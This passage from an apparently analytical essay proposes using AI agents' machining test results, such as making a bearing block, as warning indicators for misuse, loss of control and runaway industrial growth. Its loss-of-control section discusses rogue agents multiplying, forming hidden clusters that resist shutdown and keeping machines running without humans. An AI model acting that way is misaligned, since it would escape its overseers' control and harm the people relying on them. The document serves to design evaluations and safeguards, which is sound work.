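This suggests that agents will learn to hit tolerances well before they learn to make parts that last. If nobody measures surface finish, an agent trained only on inspection results might even choose a fast cut that leaves the bore the right size but too rough.

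### Results that would change these views

The result for a single bearing block shouldn't change Karvonen's view much, because that view covers trades such as construction as well as machining. A better test is whether agents match skilled machinists on unpublished drawings before they have automated much office work. If they do, Karvonen is wrong about machining. If the Remote Labor Index reaches 80% while its fabrication counterpart stays at 10%, agents do lag further behind in fabrication than in remote work.

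Comparing an agent's simulated and real pass rates before and after training can test the expectation that simulation will close the gap. Suppose training raises the simulated rate from 60% to 95%. If the real rate rises from 40% to 80%, the agent has learned something useful about machining from simulation. If the real rate reaches only 45%, the details missing from the simulation matter more than the training.

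A fair test of Keil's claim divides the number of runs that first go wrong at each step by the number that reached that step without an error. Counting first errors alone is biased against design, because some runs have already gone wrong before they reach later steps. In the earlier example, where an agent has a 10% chance of error at each of five steps, design causes 24% of the failed runs and cutting only 16%. If the error rate for design is still higher than the rates for setup and cutting after this correction, Keil is wrong about which part is easy.

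To test for the chasm, a tester can give the agent the same job both as a full drawing of the block and as an open-ended request for something to hold a certain bearing on a certain frame. Engineers who don't know who made each block would judge the results of the open-ended request. If newer models improve on the drawing but not on the request, the chasm is growing. If they improve equally on both, the chasm probably isn't a good description of fabrication.

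Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that human and organisational change limits the pace of AI's effects more than capability does. In aircraft manufacturing, for instance, customers often approve the process as well as the part, so a workshop can't hand the planning to an agent without their approval. A pass or failure in a test cell can't settle this argument, because the relevant evidence is how long workshops take to give agents real orders after the agents have shown they can fill them.

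## Using the results as indicators in threat models

Agents will probably be able to fill real orders some time before workshops place them, so a government or AI developer worried about what agents could make needs an earlier sign than those orders. A threat model describes step by step how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. An indicator is a measurement agreed in advance as a sign that one of those steps has become feasible. A pass rate on bearing blocks becomes an indicator only when somebody has written down which step it stands for and what they will do when it reaches a certain level.

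### From a pass rate to an indicator

Threat modellers first list the steps on a path to harm and identify what blocks each one today. Often the obstacle is money, a licence or a material that is hard to get, and a fabrication test is irrelevant to those steps. The test is useful only for steps where people or AI systems fail because they lack the skill to make something.

The tester then needs a harmless part that is about as hard to make as whatever the blocked step requires. Most of the difficulty comes from the narrowest tolerance, the number of setups, the metal, and how many parts have to fit together. A small group with security clearance can compare these properties and pick ordinary machine parts that match, so nobody has to make the dangerous object. The warning will come too early if the part they pick is too easy to make, and may come too late if it is too hard.

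The threshold should leave time to act. If *D* is the success rate at which the step counts as feasible, *r* is how fast success rates are rising, *a* is the time needed to put safeguards in place, and *b* is the time between tests, then the alarm should sound at

*T* = *D* − *r*(*a* + *b*)

Suppose the step becomes feasible when 80% of novices can make the part with an agent's help, and that this figure is rising by 40 percentage points a year. If safeguards take three months to put in place and the tester repeats the test every three months, the warning threshold should be 60%, because the figure could rise 20 points in those six months.

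A test with a few dozen people can't measure that rate exactly, so some alarms will be false and some real dangers will be missed. The table shows this for a group of 20 novices. In a false alarm, the alarm is triggered although the true rate is only 30%. In a miss, it isn't triggered although the true rate is 60%. The last column assumes that a miss does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, and that before the test there is a 20% chance that the true rate is 60%.

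| Alarm sounds if at least | False alarm | Miss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 succeed | 23% | 2% | 0.22 |
| 9 of 20 succeed | 11% | 6% | 0.20 |
| 10 of 20 succeed | 5% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 12 of 20 succeed | 0.5% | 40% | 0.81 |

Nine is the best of these thresholds under those assumptions, but about one alarm in three would still be false because dangerous models are the minority. Requiring alarms from both this test and a second one with 20 new people would lower the false alarm rate to about 1% but raise the miss rate to 11%. It therefore makes sense to take cheap precautions after the first alarm and save expensive ones for the second.

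OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer systems. It first warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" level, then gathered more evidence and ran further tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concludes that Astra reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding triggered stronger safeguards.

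Deciding on the action beforehand is difficult. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that the rewritten version didn't yet specify the responses to Critical capabilities. A company that reaches a threshold before agreeing on a response has to work one out while under pressure to release the model.

### Misuse by people without workshop skills

The first threat model concerns controlled hardware, meaning equipment that people need a licence to buy or export. Suppliers ask for paperwork, and a hired workshop may recognise the drawing and refuse. Someone without a licence could try to make the item themselves, but most people have never used a milling machine. A good enough agent might make up for that lack of experience.

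The natural measure is novice uplift, from the randomised comparison described earlier. In that invented example, 4 of 20 people made a good block alone and 13 of 20 did with the agent. Thirteen is well above the threshold of nine, so the result would trigger the indicator.

The group without the agent is just as important. If 12 of 20 people had succeeded alone, the block would be too easy to represent the blocked step, and 13 successes with the agent would be no warning. People in the group without the agent should have textbooks, videos and a search engine, because anyone planning misuse already has them.

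The test should include both complete beginners and people with some experience. Beginners may fail for reasons that no agent can fix from a screen, such as overtightening a vice, so people with some experience could gain more. Suppose an agent raises the success rate from 5% to 25% for beginners and from 30% to 80% for hobbyists. A tester who recruited only beginners would report a modest uplift and miss that the step has become feasible for hobbyists.

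Because the test uses harmless parts, such as a bearing block, a model that would refuse to help make controlled hardware has no reason to refuse, so the test measures what the model can do without its safeguards. That is roughly the right measure for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can often remove its refusals. For a model that people can reach only through a company's filters, the result overstates the danger, so the tester should also report a separate test of the filters.

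A machining course like the one in San Diego could run such a study with harmless parts if it assigned people to groups at random and reported each group's inspection results separately.

### AI systems that maintain their own machines

The second threat model is loss of control. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has described how AI agents outside anyone's control might spread. According to PulseAugur's summary of the argument, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, such agents could form hidden clusters that authorities would probably find impractical to shut down.

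Those clusters would run on computers that people build, power and repair. As long as rogue agents can pay for computing like any other customer, they don't need to fabricate anything. Fabrication becomes a blocking step only in a longer scenario where AI systems have to keep running without human help.

Repair is probably the better measure for that version, because machines break. If *m* is a machine's average running time between faults, *f* is the share of faults that the agent can repair, and *t* is the time since people left, the share of machines still running is

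*S* = exp(−(1 − *f*)*t*/*m*)

This assumes that faults occur at random and that repairs take no time. With one fault every 500 hours, the results after a year are:

| Faults the agent can repair | Machines still running after a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 84% |

An agent that repairs nine faults in ten would look almost self-sufficient in a short test, with 97% of its machines still running after a week, but it would lose most of them within a year. A tester who can't wait a year can introduce ordinary faults, such as a blocked coolant nozzle, a worn vice jaw or a failed fan, and count how many the agent repairs without a person touching the machine.

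Repairs also use up spare parts. Our bearing block might hold one end of a roller in the conveyor that carries metal chips away. An agent that can make the block can replace it, but it can't mill a new motor, a ball bearing or the controller's microchips. The tester should record what share of the parts on the machine's spare parts list the agent's own cell could produce. The rest have to come from suppliers, and people can stop those deliveries.

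A high repair score doesn't mean that an agent would use the skill against people. Developers test for that separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and whether it avoids bad behaviour in realistic work environments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. A high repair score would be far more worrying in a model that did badly on tests like these. A fabrication test can include a small check of this kind by telling the agent to stop halfway through a repair and logging whether it does.

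### Factories that build factories

The third threat model is that industry could grow much faster than governments can adapt if AI-run factories can build more AI-run factories. Whoever owns the factories could also gain a great deal of power. All of this could happen without a criminal or a rogue agent. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

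Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that growth would speed up before full automation, in a stage when AI directs human workers. The end-to-end test in which an operator follows instructions to the letter measures almost exactly the skill that this stage requires. A test in an unattended cell is closer to the next stage, in which robots also do the physical work.

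The share of a machine's parts that factories can make without people is a good measure of how far such growth could go. Suppose every part takes the same amount of labour, the number of workers stays fixed, and automation takes over a share *s* of the parts. If the workers all move to the remaining parts, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating half the parts allows output to double, automating 90% allows a tenfold rise, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold rise. Automating the last few parts can therefore raise output more than automating the first few hundred. Agents will probably master parts like bearing blocks early, so a bearing block is a poor choice for the final threshold.

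Speed depends on construction as well as machining. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, though ten to twelve is more usual, and over two years in most Western countries. Suppose that a factory turns out machinery worth as much as itself in a time *τ*, that all of it goes into new factories, and that each new factory takes a time *L* to build. The growth rate *r* then satisfies

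*rτ* = exp(−*rL*)

and output doubles every 0.69/*r*. If *τ* is one year, the doubling times are:

| Time to build a factory | Output doubles every |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 9 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 20 months |

In the last row, doubling the speed at which the factory makes machinery would shorten the doubling time from 20 months to 14. Building new factories in six months would shorten it to 12. A tester who measured only how fast agents make parts could overestimate the resulting growth, so this threat model also needs figures on construction.

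An old case shows how an indicator for this path could go wrong. *Beyond chatbots*, from the Swiss business school IMD, mentions the "dark factory" where the Japanese company FANUC has robots build robots. An indicator defined as "robots build robots" would already have been triggered, without any explosion in output. FANUC still depends on people for design, repairs and many of its components.

The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes an opposite case, General Motors' attempt in the 1980s to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, with no people. The robots couldn't tell car models apart or paint properly, costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the plant. Anyone who had taken the announcement as the sign that factories could run without people would have been badly wrong. In 2024 there were still only 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing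 workers worldwide.

Rapid growth in robot production isn't a reliable sign either. Epoch AI finds that wars have sped up the growth of comparable industries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would imply production doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for more established types. People staffed those wartime factories, so growth this fast wouldn't show that AI was running production. To tell the difference, the tester has to count hours of human work per part and compare the cost per verified part with an ordinary workshop's price for the same drawing.

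### An indicator table with harmless parts

The thresholds below are invented, and a real group would have to argue about each of them. The parts are all ordinary machine components.

| Threat model | Harmless test | Threshold | Action agreed in advance | Likely cause of a false alarm | Likely cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Novices make the stainless steel bearing block | At least 9 of 20 succeed with the agent and at most 4 of 20 without it | Developer repeats the test and checks who its engineering customers are | Block is easier than the blocked step | Hobbyists gain more than novices |
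| Loss of control | Agent looks after a milling cell with 60 planted breakdowns | 57 repaired with nobody touching the cell | Developer asks for an outside review before giving the model control of machines | Engineers prepared the cell for those breakdowns | Rare faults don't appear in the set |
| Rapid growth | Unattended cells make a milling machine's parts from unpublished drawings | 90% of the parts, at or below a workshop's price | Government starts a quarterly survey of automated factories | Test leaves out motors and chips | New machines need fewer parts |

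The threshold of 57 repairs, or 95% of the total, is deliberately lower than what a cell would need to last a year by itself. If the threshold were 99%, the reviewers would start work only after the capability had arrived.

The actions are also fairly mild, because each row would rest on little evidence. If 9 of 20 people make a good block, a developer is more likely to keep a promise to repeat the test than a promise to withdraw the model. If the second test gives a similar result, the group can move to the stronger measures it wrote down alongside the mild ones.

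The threat model should also record what would justify lifting the precautions. For misuse, that might be a new filter that stops nearly all dangerous requests in a separate test. Without such a rule, precautions tend to outlast the reason for them, and people become reluctant to agree to them in the first place.

### What developers' frameworks cover

None of the three leading developers' frameworks appears to have a threshold for physical fabrication. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) stated that this framework remained the foundation, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research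 and misalignment.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version came closer to covering fabrication than rival companies' policies did, because it included AI that could automate the research of large expert teams in fields such as energy and robotics. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for risk reports and external review. Anthropic could include a table like the one above in a risk report without changing the policy.

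OpenAI's criteria can help decide whether fabrication should have its own threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. An end-to-end test would make fabrication measurable, and a comparison with the novices who work without an agent would show how much of the danger is new.

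Fabrication has difficulty meeting OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One object from a beginner's workshop would rarely cause that much harm by itself. Making equipment is more likely to matter as one step on a path that developers already track, so a fabrication score probably belongs inside the existing categories as a supporting measure. Loss of control and rapid growth could do enough damage to qualify, but the path from machining to harm is longer and less certain. OpenAI keeps a list of "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet its criteria and need better threat models, and fabrication would fit there quite well.

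OpenAI says it works with industry collaborators on safe deployment for engineering use. Its general measures also apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use them, and, once customers have access, protections against misuse and misalignment, including safeguards that block requests.

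Blocking harmful requests is harder in engineering than in chemistry or hacking, where the aim is often clear from the request. A STEP file of a block with one bore and two bolt holes could be for a conveyor, a telescope or almost anything else. An industry partner usually knows the customer and the product, so working with partners may catch more misuse than a filter would. But the misuse model is about individual users who have no partner to vouch for them, and this approach won't help with them.

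### Export controls and printer safeguards

About forty countries already control exports of some machine tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, based on how many axes a machine can move together and how precisely it can repeat a position. These controls don't cover many ordinary three-axis mills, including plenty that could make our bearing block. Some manufacturers of advanced machines also fit a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it to another site.

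These controls depend on good parts requiring good machines. An agent that measures often and corrects well might make good machines slightly less necessary. A tester could check for this by having an agent and a skilled machinist each make the same harmless part from the same drawing, on both a new mill and a worn one. If the machinist's pass rate falls from 90% to 50% on the worn mill while the agent's stays at 90%, the agent is compensating for the wear, and the authority that writes the control list would want to know.

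3D printers are cheap and require no license, so lawmakers have tried to build restrictions into the machines. Early in 2026, New York, Washington state and California considered bills that would require printers to detect firearm files and refuse to print them. New York's proposal, as introduced, also covered machines that cut shapes from digital files, which would include the mill that makes our block.

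Such a filter has a severe problem with false alarms. Suppose one file in 100,000 is forbidden, and the filter catches 90% of forbidden files while wrongly blocking only 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 files, it would block about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 forbidden ones. More than 99% of its refusals would therefore be mistakes, many of them affecting people printing ordinary parts such as brackets.

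The filter could still be worth having if a refusal only delays the user briefly. For the misuse indicator, it mainly affects the path. A tester who assumes unrestricted machines should repeat the novice test with whatever safeguards the law requires. The harmless part would normally pass the filter, so the second run would show how much trouble the filter causes ordinary users. A separate team with legal permission would have to test how well it blocks forbidden files.

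### Is fabrication skill really what holds people back?

Critics can fairly argue that machining skill isn't the main obstacle for a threat actor. Materials may be harder to get than machining advice, and machines, tooling and workspace cost money. If those are the real limits, an agent that can make a perfect bearing block adds very little to the threat.

How much an agent increases the number of people able to make a restricted item depends on whether the people who lack the skill also lack access to the material. Suppose 1,000 people want to make the item, 50 of them have the skill and 20 can get the material. If skill and access are unrelated, we would expect one person to have both. If an agent raised the number with enough skill to 500, we would expect ten. But people who can get a specialised material often work in the trade. If 16 of those 20 could already make the item, the agent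 would add at most four people, which is a 25% increase instead of a tenfold one.

A machining test can't show who has access to the necessary materials and money. That takes a survey, and police or licensing authorities may have better data for it than AI developers do. It is sensible to include materials and money in the threat model as separate steps, each with its own evidence, and to treat the fabrication indicator as a sign that one barrier has fallen. If the other barriers are strong, the agreed action can be as small as a letter to the authority responsible for them.

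Workshops can screen orders too. A machinist who receives a suspicious drawing can refuse the job or call the police, and an AI model could help by flagging unusual requests. Screening would be worth supporting even if agents never improved, but it covers only people who place orders. Someone who can make the part at home with an agent's help never has to show anyone a drawing. A rise in novice uplift would therefore reduce the value of screening just when governments might be relying on it, so the two should be measured together.

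Another objection is that a general fabrication score may not track any particular threat. Two agents could both score 60% on the five test parts from the earlier section, with one failing at stainless steel and the other at assemblies, and only one of these failures may matter to a given path. METR seems to have had a related concern about overly specific tests. According to PulseAugur, it gave a rogue replication threshold lower priority and focused on core abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy.

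METR's choice suggests that a dedicated fabrication threshold for loss of control isn't urgent. An agent that couldn't manage its own money, computing and security would hardly get as far as repairing machines, and general tests would detect those abilities earlier. The case for a fabrication test is stronger for misuse, where a person supplies the planning and the motive, so an agent that is far from autonomous can still provide the missing skill. The five parts should therefore have separate scores, and each threat model should use only the scores that match its blocked step.

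For rapid growth, laboratory tests can give an early hint, but factory statistics would be better evidence once the process had begun. Employment per machine, the price of simple parts and the time between ordering and delivery all come from real production, so they already reflect the unforeseen integration problems that Andy expects. These figures arrive late, but a government could use the test to decide when to start collecting them.

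### How much to publish

An outsider can't trust an indicator without knowing how the tester arrived at it, which is a good reason to publish. Before the first test, testers can publish the method, the rules for operators, the thresholds, the agreed actions and one example of each part. A drawing of a bearing block, for instance, reveals nothing sensitive because the part is already common in machinery catalogues.

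The link between the harmless part and the step it represents needs more care. A reader who learned that a certain piece of controlled hardware is about as hard to make as a certain bracket would know what to practise. The group that chose the part should share that comparison only with a few cleared reviewers, who can check it. The public report can give the general reason for the choice, such as "a close fit in a tough metal".

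Publishing detailed results also carries some risk. A pass rate helps governments and researchers, but a full transcript of an agent teaching a beginner to hold a narrow tolerance could be a very good lesson for anyone who reads it. If the uplift is small, withholding the transcript would gain little, because the lesson is about bearing blocks and books and videos already offer similar ones. If the uplift is large, the tester could send the transcripts to the developer and a government institute and publish only a summary of the errors.

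The tasks themselves could speed up progress. Developers can use a set of drawings with an automatic score for training as well as for benchmarking. Andy suspects that machine shops' old hard drives hold "an incredible RL dataset" of drawings and inspection records paired with the G-code that made the parts. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its scores.) A large public test with inspected parts would be a smaller, tidier version of that dataset. Publishing it would help manufacturers who want better tools but also bring forward the capability that the indicator is meant to detect.

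For a first study with twenty drawings, this effect is probably negligible, and the benefits of openness outweigh it. But the owner of a future cell that makes and measures thousands of different parts would do better to publish the totals, keep the pairs of programs and measurements private, and let other researchers send their own agents to the cell.

The last choice is when to disclose a result. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a tester can tell the developer at once and the public after a fixed delay, perhaps 90 days, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The delay should be fixed because the developer has a commercial reason to prefer a later date. It should be shorter if the model's weights are already public, since the developer can't recall them and the people who guard materials and machines need the warning sooner.
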